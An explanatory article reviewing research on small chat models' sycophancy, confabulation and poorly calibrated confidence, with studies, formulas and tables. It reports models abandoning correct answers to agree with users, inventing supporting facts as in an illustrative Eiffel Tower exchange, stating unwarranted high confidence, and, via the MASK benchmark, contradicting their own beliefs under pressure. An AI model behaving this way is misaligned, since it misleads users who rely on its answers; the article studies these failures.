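# Small language models: agreement with the user, invented facts and unreliable confidence

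## What is a small chat model, and what do agreement, confabulation and confidence mean here?

A small chat model is a language model that answers questions in conversation and is small enough to run on a laptop or phone instead of in a data centre. People choose such models to work offline, keep private documents on their own machines, or avoid paying for each query. Small models are often said to agree with whatever the user claims, invent facts when they lack the answer, and sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. Each of these behaviours needs its own test, because a model can show any one of them without the other two.

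### How a model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of calculations that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the actual continuations of sample texts. After each comparison, it adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Anything the model retains about geography or chemistry is spread across these parameters, with no separate store of sentences to look up.

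Parameters take up memory, so their number largely determines where a model can run. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, which has about four billion parameters, needs roughly 16.1 GB at 32 bits per parameter, 8.1 GB at 16 bits and 4.0 GB at 8 bits. A conversation requires additional working memory.

The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.25. Software that always picks the most probable token will produce "Canberra" every time, but if it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will produce "Sydney" in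 about one answer out of four. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Low values keep the output to high-probability tokens, and higher values bring more variety and more risk of error (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*). The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of that product, called the log-probability.

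Nothing in this loop checks a statement against the world. The loop also doesn't stop when the model lacks knowledge, because some token is always the most probable one. The model writes "I don't know" only when those words are a likely continuation. If a user asks how sure the model is and it writes "95%", the software has picked those characters in the same way as the rest of the answer. Whether that figure tracks the probability the model assigned to its answer has to be measured.

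A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Developers train it further to make an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. They typically start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or an automatic scorer rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions helps to find the cause of a habit. If only the instruction-tuned version has the habit, it probably came from the further training.

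### How small is small

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting such models into a mobile game, sets the limit at about 3 billion parameters. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion, as well as definitions that require only that a model run at practical speed on consumer hardware. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) found definitions that allow up to 24 billion, and general reference works allow up to about 40 billion. The press also uses the term loosely, as when *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (The Indian Express, August 2026) described a 30-billion-parameter model as small because it runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card.

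Because models can be compressed, fitting on a phone is now a poor guide to a model's parameter count. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presents a 27-billion-parameter model that would take up about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The phone version uses just over one bit per parameter and takes up 3.9 GB, about as much as Qwen3 4B at 8 bits. According to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, this version kept 90% of the original's performance in PrismML's own tests, with larger losses in areas such as image understanding and following instructions. Findings about a 4-billion-parameter model may not apply to it, even though both fit on a phone.

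Here, "small model" means a chat model of up to about 14 billion parameters that can run on a consumer device. This limit matches the sizes tested in the research. For example, Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, ran eleven instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a single MacBook Air. Small models in current use include Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, at 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 4, at 2, 4 and 12 billion. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a study of how to read factual evidence from token probabilities, tested all of these in both base and instruction-tuned form. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters, and IBM's Granite and Mistral's Ministral families also include models under 10 billion. Published measurements often cover models a generation older than the ones people download.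 Shen's paper dates from August 2026 but tests Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Gemma 3.

### Three failures in one exchange

In this invented exchange, a user asks a small model when the Eiffel Tower opened, and it correctly answers 1889. The user objects that it was 1899. The model replies, "You're right, it was 1899. A fire in Henri Vasseur's workshop delayed the opening by ten years." When the user asks how sure it is, the model writes "95%".

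The change of date is sycophancy, because the model had just given the right year and only the user's objection came in between. The fire and Henri Vasseur are confabulation, because the user mentioned neither and there was no such event. The 95% figure is a matter of confidence, and it would deserve attention even if the model had got the date wrong without any objection from the user.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A model that kept its answer of 1889 when the user disagreed might still invent a workshop fire when asked about the construction. If it instead changed the date to agree with the user, it might add that it was only 50% sure, which would give the user a reason to check.

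### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with a claim because the user made it. To test for it, a researcher repeats the same question with the user's view removed or reversed and checks whether the model's answer changes. Sycophancy is called factual when the model abandons a checkable fact to agree with the user. Opinion sycophancy concerns questions with no single right answer, as when a model encourages one user who wants to leave a job and discourages another who has doubts about the same plan.

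Studies of factual sycophancy usually count flips, which are changes from a correct answer to a wrong one after someone endorses the wrong one. Dropping a wrong answer after a fair correction is not sycophancy. Opinion cases are harder to judge, because a user's view may carry real information about the user's circumstances. Atwell and colleagues propose counting only how far a model shifts beyond what an ideally rational reasoner would on the same evidence. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that this leaves open what the rational baseline should be.

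Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied models openly giving in to users on verifiable claims and 30 studied models openly endorsing users' opinions. Fewer papers looked at flattery and emotional validation, which fall outside the definition used here. The team also surveyed 106 researchers, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. However, the researchers differed widely over which of 24 behaviours count as sycophancy. They gave the highest rating to the behaviour in the Eiffel Tower example, where a model changes from a correct position to an incorrect one after the user pushes back.

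The definition of sycophancy can reverse how models rank. SycEval, a benchmark built on factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence about how a model will respond to someone's business plan. Ye and colleagues also treat sycophancy purely as a pattern in output, without assuming that the model wants to please, because intent is rarely observable in these experiments.

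### Confabulation, lies and slips

The term confabulation comes from the study of human memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces it to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients, and adds that in 1901 Bonhoeffer identified a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient appears to fabricate a memory to cover a gap. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, whose memory is impaired after frontal brain damage. He says he has been married for four months, but it has been 30 years. When asked how he could already have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. The second claim supports the first, much as the workshop fire supports the date 1899.

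Many papers call the equivalent fault in language models hallucination. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, objected that a hallucination is a perception of something absent, and a language model has no sensory experience. They proposed confabulation instead, which is also a metaphor from psychiatry and has misleading associations of its own. De Boer and colleagues, who are psychiatric researchers, say that language models resemble people who confabulate in their observable behaviour, because both fill gaps with coherent material, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Calling a model's output confabulation does not imply that the model believes it, feels embarrassed or remembers a past.

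Here, a confabulation is a fluent, specific and false statement that a model produces when it has no usable memory of the fact. Bortolotti would drop "false" from the human definition, because a person with no access to the evidence can still be right by accident. Without that word, a model's lucky guess would also count as a confabulation, but tests that score only wrong answers miss it.

Confabulating differs from lying because a liar believes the statement is false and means to deceive, whereas Henry is sincere. A false sentence from a model is not enough to establish belief or intent, so calling it confabulation implies nothing about either.

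Slips are harder to separate from confabulation because the two look identical on the page. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked a model each trivia question six times, once taking the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. If the correct answer never appeared, they classed the fact as missing. If it appeared all six times, they asked again under altered prompts, and the models then answered wrongly in 4% to 24% of these cases. The rate was highest when a few false question-and-answer pairs came before the question, but some slips occurred even when the prompt told the model to be entirely factual and precise. Under that instruction, Gemma-2-9B called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon", although it had earlier answered "pentahedron".

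Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test this distinction by rephrasing a question without adding hints and checking whether the model answers any version correctly. If it does, the model could retrieve the fact but made a mistake. If it never does, and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rephrasings gave fairly stable labels, but another might still produce the right answer, so the test can overstate how much knowledge a model lacks.

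Researchers define confabulation differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits the term to arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes doesn't. Kim and colleagues would count that as a slip, since the model does sometimes give the right answer. De Boer and colleagues exclude misconceptions learned from bad training data, but a model that repeats one under every phrasing would fail Kim and colleagues' test just as if it had invented the answer. Measured confabulation rates therefore probably include some false claims that the model accurately recalled from its training data.

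### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. An internal signal is any information about likely correctness in the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers, or the hidden states (the intermediate numbers the model computes before producing a token). An internal signal may exist even if it is not reflected in what the model writes.

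A single "95%" on a wrong answer proves little, since one in twenty such answers ought to be wrong. Judging confidence takes many answers. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right: of all the answers given at 80%, four in five should be correct. The usual summary of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

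$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence. A score of zero means that acc equals conf in every bin.

Discrimination is whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

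Suppose a model gives ten answers, three of them right, and states 95% confidence in each. All ten fall in one bin, where the share correct is 0.30, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The AUROC is 0.5 because all 21 possible pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties. A second model states 90% on the three right answers and 60% on the seven wrong ones. The gap is 0.10 in the upper bin and 0.60 in the lower, so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.45. That is still bad, but the AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairings. A user who learned the second model's habits could accept every answer at 90% and look up every answer at 60%, but the first model's constant 95% gives no way to separate right answers from wrong ones.

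Good calibration alone would not fix that. If the first model wrote 30% every time, its ECE would fall to zero but its AUROC would stay at 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures because of this possibility. Real small models err toward overconfidence, like the constant 95%. Across Shen's eleven models and two tests, the median stated confidence never fell below 80%.

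## Do smaller models give up correct answers more easily than larger ones?

Among instruction-tuned models from the same family, smaller ones usually give up correct answers more easily when the user's wrong claim is in the same message as the question. Outside those conditions, the evidence is mixed. At least one very large model gives in more often than several small ones, and a model that resists a wrong claim in the question may still drop its answer when the user objects afterwards.

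Counting how often a model gives up a correct answer doesn't show why it did so. The model may have only slightly favoured that answer to begin with, or the user's words may have had a large effect on it. Model size could affect either of these.

### Truth margin and push

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure these two things separately. They give a model a question with one true and one false option and read the probability it assigns to each. The truth margin is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

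$$S = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

A positive margin means that the model favours the true answer, and a negative one means that it favours the false answer. Write $S_0$ for the margin on the plain question and $S_t$ for the margin once the prompt also contains some pressure towards the false answer. The push is the amount of margin that the pressure removes, $S_0 - S_t$. A model that starts on the right side flips when

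$$S_0 - S_t > S_0,$$

that is, when the push exceeds the starting margin. The unit on this scale is the logit. One extra logit multiplies the odds in favour of the true answer by about 2.7.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" 88% and "Sydney" 12%, a margin of about 2 in log-odds. The user then says the capital is surely Sydney, which lowers the margin by 3, to −1. The model now gives Sydney about 73% and answers wrongly. A second model starts with a margin of 8, or more than 99.9% for Canberra. The same remark lowers its margin to 5, which still leaves Canberra above 99%. Someone who saw only the two answers would conclude that the second model resists users better, although the remark lowered both margins by the same amount.

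Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, use almost the same split and point out that a large margin protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions. De Marez and colleagues worry that training models to be less overconfident could make flips more common by shrinking the margins that help models withstand a user's pushback, though nobody has yet shown this effect.

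### Which kinds of pressure cause flips

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models ranged from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and came from six families: OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, and Llama 3.2. The questions came from PlausibleQA, which supplies believable wrong answers for each question. They showed each model the true answer beside one of five wrong ones, in both orders, so that any bias toward option A or B would cancel out.

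To measure the loss of knowledge a model already had, the team kept a question only if that model preferred the true option without any pressure and also gave the right answer in at least one of 20 free replies. Among the questions kept, the median was 19 correct replies out of 20.

They then added one of 13 pieces of text to the prompt. Eight of these endorsed the wrong answer, and the other five only gave social context, such as that the user was a professor. The flip rates below are averages over all 56 models.

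| Text added to the question | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 0.55 |
| The user believes it and is very sure | 0.47 |
| A random person testifies to it | 0.46 |
| The user believes it, one step less sure | 0.34 |
| The user offers money for it | 0.33 |
| The user believes it, two steps less sure | 0.24 |
| A majority of people believe it | 0.21 |
| The user believes it but is very unsure | 0.17 |
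| Social context that endorses no answer | under 0.01 |

Even when the user sounds very unsure, models give up about one in six known answers, and the rate climbs faster as the user sounds more certain. The order of the rows also holds for most individual models; the median rank correlation between a model's order and the overall order is 0.93.

The last row shows that a user's status alone has almost no effect. The five control texts can't show whether endorsement causes the whole effect, because none of them names the wrong answer. Yao and colleagues included a control that does, a sentence saying only that one of the listed options is B. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B. Some of what looks like deference is therefore a simpler reaction to seeing an option named before answering.

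Model size also affects which sources influence a model most. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the user's own opinion had slightly more influence than a professor's on the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model tested, which has 7 billion parameters. In larger models the balance shifted towards the professor, by about two logits at 72 billion. A professor's claim influenced the 7-billion model much more than a bare mention of the answer, but a warning that a source was unreliable had little effect. Attributing the wrong answer to a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" reduced its influence by only 0.2 logits compared with a bare mention. The reduction was 3.6 to 4.3 logits in Qwen2.5 models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, but only 0.7 in the 70-billion Llama 3.1, so the ability to discount unreliable sources doesn't depend on size alone.

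### Instruction tuning helps large models more reliably

De Marez and colleagues compared models by their worst-case flip rate, which is the flip rate under whichever kind of pressure damaged the model most. They paired 23 base models with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Tuning lowered the worst-case flip rate in 17 pairs and raised it in six. Five of those six pairs were models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. The sixth was Qwen3-14B, which the team treats as an anomaly.

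Tuning helped models above 7 billion parameters consistently enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 on a simple sign test). The benefit was not consistent in models below that size (p = 0.77). Among these smaller models, tuning lowered the worst-case flip rate by a median of 0.09 in those it helped and raised it by a median of 0.42 in those it hurt.

The results don't support a threshold at 4 or 7 billion parameters. Only Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 switched once from harm to benefit as they grew, while the other four families went back and forth. The team's statistical model, which used size, training stage and family, explained about half of the variation between models, mostly through size and its interaction with tuning.

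Flip rates fell as tuned models grew, both on the questions where a model had its smallest margins and on those where it had its largest. Flip rates among base models showed no clear trend with size, but few users would choose a base model for conversation.

### Why the smallest tuned models gain so little

The truth margin and the push explain most of this pattern. Across all matched pairs, tuning raised the median truth margin by 10.75 logits, which multiplies the odds on the true answer by more than 40,000. It also increased the push by a median of 2.67 logits. The margin usually grew much more than the push, and the overall flip rate on identical questions fell from 23.3% to 16.3%.

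Tuned models shift further than base models partly because their margins vary over a range nearly four times as wide. The same remark can therefore move them further in logits without having a greater relative effect. When the team divided each shift by the spread of that model's own margins, the average difference between base and tuned models nearly disappeared. This suggests that tuning mostly makes models more confident in the correct answer and does little to make them less responsive to pressure.

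In models of 2 billion parameters or fewer, by contrast, tuning increased the margin only modestly and made the models more sensitive to pressure, even after the correction for scale. As a made-up example, suppose tuning raises a tiny model's margin on some fact from 2 to 3 logits, but a user's remark now reduces the margin by 4 logits instead of 1.5. The base model keeps its answer with half a logit to spare, while the tuned model changes its answer despite starting with a larger margin.

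Tuned models improve more with size than base models do. Between the smallest and largest tuned model in a family, the median margin rose by 7.68 logits and the push shrank by 1.44. In base models, the margin rose by only 2.88 logits and the push grew slightly. The base models' flip rate barely improved, because the larger margin prevented some flips while the larger push caused others.

De Marez and colleagues also tested whether the margin and the push are enough to explain the reversal at small sizes. In a simulation, they gave base and tuned models the same average margin and the same average push, then recalculated the flips. The share of the variation that came from the interaction between size and tuning dropped by about 80%, which leaves little for a third mechanism to explain.

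Small models start with small margins partly because they hold many facts weakly, which is a separate problem from how they treat users. The filtering in this experiment reduces that effect by removing the facts a model can't produce at all. People using a small model don't get that filter, so flips on obscure questions are probably more common than these figures suggest.

### How far the result can be trusted

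The paired comparison contains 28,704 observations, but they come from only 87 distinct questions, repeated across wrong answers, kinds of pressure and models. The fall from 23.3% to 16.3% holds up when the team allows for the small number of questions, but not when they allow for the small number of model pairs, because the direction of the effect changes with model size. Tuning another small model therefore won't necessarily bring a seven-point benefit.

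The two-option format also limits the test, because it shows the model the true answer and leaves no room for a reply such as "I have 1889, but you may be thinking of another event." In a free reply, the model might correct the user politely, or it might invent reasons to accept the user's version. The test also reads the probabilities straight after the question, so it doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning before answering.

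Another limitation is that the study covers Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 but not their successors, and results can change considerably from one generation to the next. Qwen3-14B was the only larger model that tuning made less robust. Its predecessor, the tuned Qwen2.5 14B, hardly moved in one of Yao and colleagues' tests, where a plain statement of the user's opinion pushed it by 0.75 logits against a typical lead of about 10.

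Yao and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion, and found that the push from a user's opinion did not generally weaken with size, so the size trend may not continue indefinitely. The user's plain opinion moved Llama 3.1 by 2 to 4 logits at both sizes, and among the tuned Qwen2.5 models the largest pushes came at 32 and 72 billion. Size also did little to make base models firmer, and the 70-billion Llama base model held its answers less firmly than the tuned 8-billion one.

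This differs from the fall in push that De Marez and colleagues report for tuned models, but their study includes models far below 2 billion parameters, where tuning increased sensitivity most, while Yao and colleagues start at 7 billion. The push may shrink mainly among the smallest models and then level off. That would fit both sets of results, though neither team has tested it directly.

### Why other studies disagree about size

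Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, each once in neutral form and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. Their main measure is the follow rate, the share of all questions on which the model gave the expert's wrong answer. This includes questions the model had already got wrong, which raises the figure for weak models. The right-hand column below gives the rate for only the questions that the model first answered correctly, calculated from the study's counts.

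| Model | Followed the false claim, all questions | Followed it after first answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 1% |

The correction makes little difference to the trend. In both open families the larger models flip much less, which agrees with De Marez and colleagues. But the trend can disappear when models from different families are compared. GPT-4 is almost certainly far larger than any of the Qwen or Gemma models here, yet it abandoned about three-quarters of its correct answers. It also assigned more probability to its wrong answers under pressure (94.8%) than it had to its correct ones without it (86.9%). GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sold as its smaller model,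 abandoned 7%. The difference presumably comes from how the later models were trained, but Celebi and colleagues say they can't identify the cause from their data.

A comparison across model families therefore mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else that developers do differently. This may be why Zhang and colleagues (2025), according to De Marez and colleagues, found no clear relation between size and sycophancy across families in scientific question answering. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises the same work as showing that the effect of pressure varies with the training strategy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) likewise found, using mostly moral judgements, that training after the base model can make models yield more or less.

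Two studies of Llama 2 have findings that are hard to reconcile. Ranaldi and Pucci (2023), in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, gave three sizes of Llama 2 chat model a hint from the user and asked whether they agreed. On factual and commonsense questions, the 7-billion model followed wrong hints more than the 70-billion one did, but on political and philosophical opinions, the larger models agreed with users more. Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, used several of the same question sets with the same three sizes of Llama 2 and concluded that the largest was the easiest to influence.

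In Anagnostidis and Bulian's experiment, the advice came from another language model, which argued for each possible answer in turn. They measured influence, which is how often the model receiving the advice chose the recommended answer. Influence was about 0.7 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.92 to 0.93 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The layout of their table doesn't make it entirely clear which model gave the advice and which received it, so these figures follow the reading that fits their conclusion. On the other reading, the 70-billion-parameter model was a much more persuasive adviser, and the size of the recipient made little difference.

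Influence also counts both right and wrong advice, but that can't account for the whole difference. On a two-option question, a model that accepted every correct suggestion would still have to accept 84% of the wrong ones to reach an influence of 0.92.

Whether the user gives an argument may matter more. In a separate test on school mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 followed a wrong number 98% of the time when it was simply asserted, but only 16% of the time when it came with an explanation, presumably because the flaws in the reasoning were visible. A larger model is more likely to detect such flaws, but a plausible argument may also influence it more. Which effect is stronger could depend on the questions. Nobody has run both designs on the same models, so the conflict over Llama 2 remains unresolved.

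The MASK benchmark often comes up in this debate, but it tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a situation gives it a reason to, rather than whether it gives up correct answers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of situation, including inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods, and defending an earlier false statement. Across 27 models, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest under this pressure, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computing power and honesty.

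The MASK result is compatible with small models giving up correct answers more often. A model that writes a false press release on request may know what is true and still follow the instruction. Larger models generally follow complicated instructions better, so MASK may penalize them partly for this skill. A user who gets a date wrong in good faith isn't asking for a lie, so a high MASK score is weak evidence of how a model will respond to the mistake.

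The type of pressure can also change how models rank, even when size plays no part. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven large commercial models, mainly on moral judgements. They ranked the models by how readily they gave way to a stated opposing opinion and to a bare challenge, and the correlation between the two rankings was, on average, practically zero. GPT-5 mini shifted more than any other model in response to an opinion, although in PARROT it had followed only 6% of false expert claims about facts. Huang and Zhang also found that the same opinion shifted answers about 40 percentage points more on questions where a model's own answers were nearly evenly split than on those where it always gave the same verdict. Two studies can therefore reach different results for the same model only because one asked harder questions.

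### When the user objects after the answer

In the Eiffel Tower example, the model had already said 1889 when the user objected. De Marez and colleagues didn't test that situation, and the truth margin is a much weaker predictor of what a model does in it.

Yao and colleagues had models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answer, then sent a reply. When the reply was only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The tuned models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely. Even among the fifth of answers they had held most firmly, they dropped between 6% and 52%, depending on the model.

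The models gave up correct answers more often when the user named an alternative. The tuned models flipped on 12% to 52% of the questions they had right when "I think the answer is B" was in the same message as the question, and on 61% to 100% when the same sentence was sent as a reply to their answer. The tuned OLMo 2 models gave up all of their firmest answers, and the tuned Mistral and Llama 3.1 models gave up nearly all of theirs.

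There is little evidence on whether larger models resist pressure better over several turns. Yao and colleagues compared model sizes only on margins and pushes in single messages. They report that SYCON Bench (Hong and colleagues, 2025), which tests longer dialogues, found that the larger of its 17 models resisted better. Zhang and colleagues, who also tested models over several turns, saw no clear trend.

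Small models don't always collapse this way. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B gave up nearly all the answers it was least confident in, but only about a quarter of those it was most confident in. On that most confident group, it gave in to the user less often than its base model did. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of its training was responsible.

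## Why do chat models echo a user's opinions and wording?

In early tests, larger models repeated a user's opinions more often than smaller ones did. Perez and colleagues (2022) ran these tests on models built at Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. Summarising the results in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) report that training on human ratings didn't reduce this agreement and sometimes increased it.

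Wei and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on Google's PaLM models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Each prompt described a user's views and asked the model to choose an answer to a survey question. The questions were about politics, philosophy or language research and had no right answers. The models' choices matched the user's view 19.8% more often at 62 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and another 10.0% more often at 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased matching by 26.0% in the smallest model. When the prompt left out the user's views, the models did not favour the answers that would have matched them, so the description of the user must have caused the match.

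In a footnote, Wei and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user. If a user is introduced as liberal and asks a question about taxes, the model has to infer which answer a liberal would favor. A small model could fail to echo the user because it misses that connection.

The truth margin may also explain why small models could be weaker on facts and yet echo opinions less. On a factual question, a larger model usually starts with a bigger lead for the true answer, which makes it less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. When a question has no true answer, there is no such lead, and the larger model's better grasp of what the user thinks could make it agree more. This is also a hypothesis, but it fits the split between facts and opinions that Ranaldi and Pucci found in Llama 2.

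Even the larger PaLM models could abandon a correct answer to agree with a user. Wei and colleagues gave the tuned versions 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum, but models of every size tended to switch when a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor agreed with it. In preliminary trials, the researchers also noticed little of this behaviour in the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard.

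### How ratings can teach agreement

The usual explanation for echoing is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters pick the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a separate preference model, which scores the chat model's answers during training. If raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views, the preference model learns to score such answers higher, and the chat model learns to produce them.

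Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence of each step. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of human ratings, HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the rater's choice:

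$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters favour the feature, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that the researchers had set aside. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

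Training can turn a small lean like this into a large one. The standard setup rewards the chat model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting from its starting behaviour, with the penalty weighted by a number $\beta$. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer 56% of the time, which gives a score difference of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 11, so a model that agreed in 10% of cases now agrees in about 55%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the two answers score equally in every other respect. A correct answer normally scores higher for being correct, which can cancel the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of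 this amplification and traces it to the preference data.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence for the later steps. As they optimised answers harder against the preference model Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also used the preference model to select the best of several answers. The answers it selected were less truthful than those it selected when the prompt included a user explicitly asking for the truth. People and preference models usually rated a truthful answer above one that confirmed a user's mistake, but they sometimes rated a well-written confirmation higher.

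### What later work adds to this explanation

Agreement is often the right response, so ratings that favor it aren't necessarily flawed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three collections of human ratings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

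| Collection of ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, has the opposite pattern. These differences depend on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge, and a general human taste for flattery doesn't explain them. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from many valid claims that agreement is generally rewarded, and then agree when it shouldn't.

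Models also pick up some of this habit before they are trained on human ratings. The tuned PaLM models had learned from example tasks with answers, not from human preferences, and they still echoed users more than their base versions did. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) found something similar in newer models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Parikh asked the models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat, and then asked again with the user saying they had settled on that option. The table shows how much agreement rose, in percentage points.

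| Stage of training | OLMo 3 7B | Tulu 3 8B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1 | +2 | +19 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +13 | +20 | +19 |
| After direct preference optimisation | +18 | +24 | +42 |
| After reinforcement learning | +18 | +24 | +36 |

Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate preference model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rise came at this stage, which fits the usual explanation. In both small models, most of it came earlier, when they were only imitating example conversations. Those examples may already have contained agreeable answers, but Parikh didn't examine them. The estimates for the small models are uncertain by up to roughly ten points in either direction, so their later increases could be noise.

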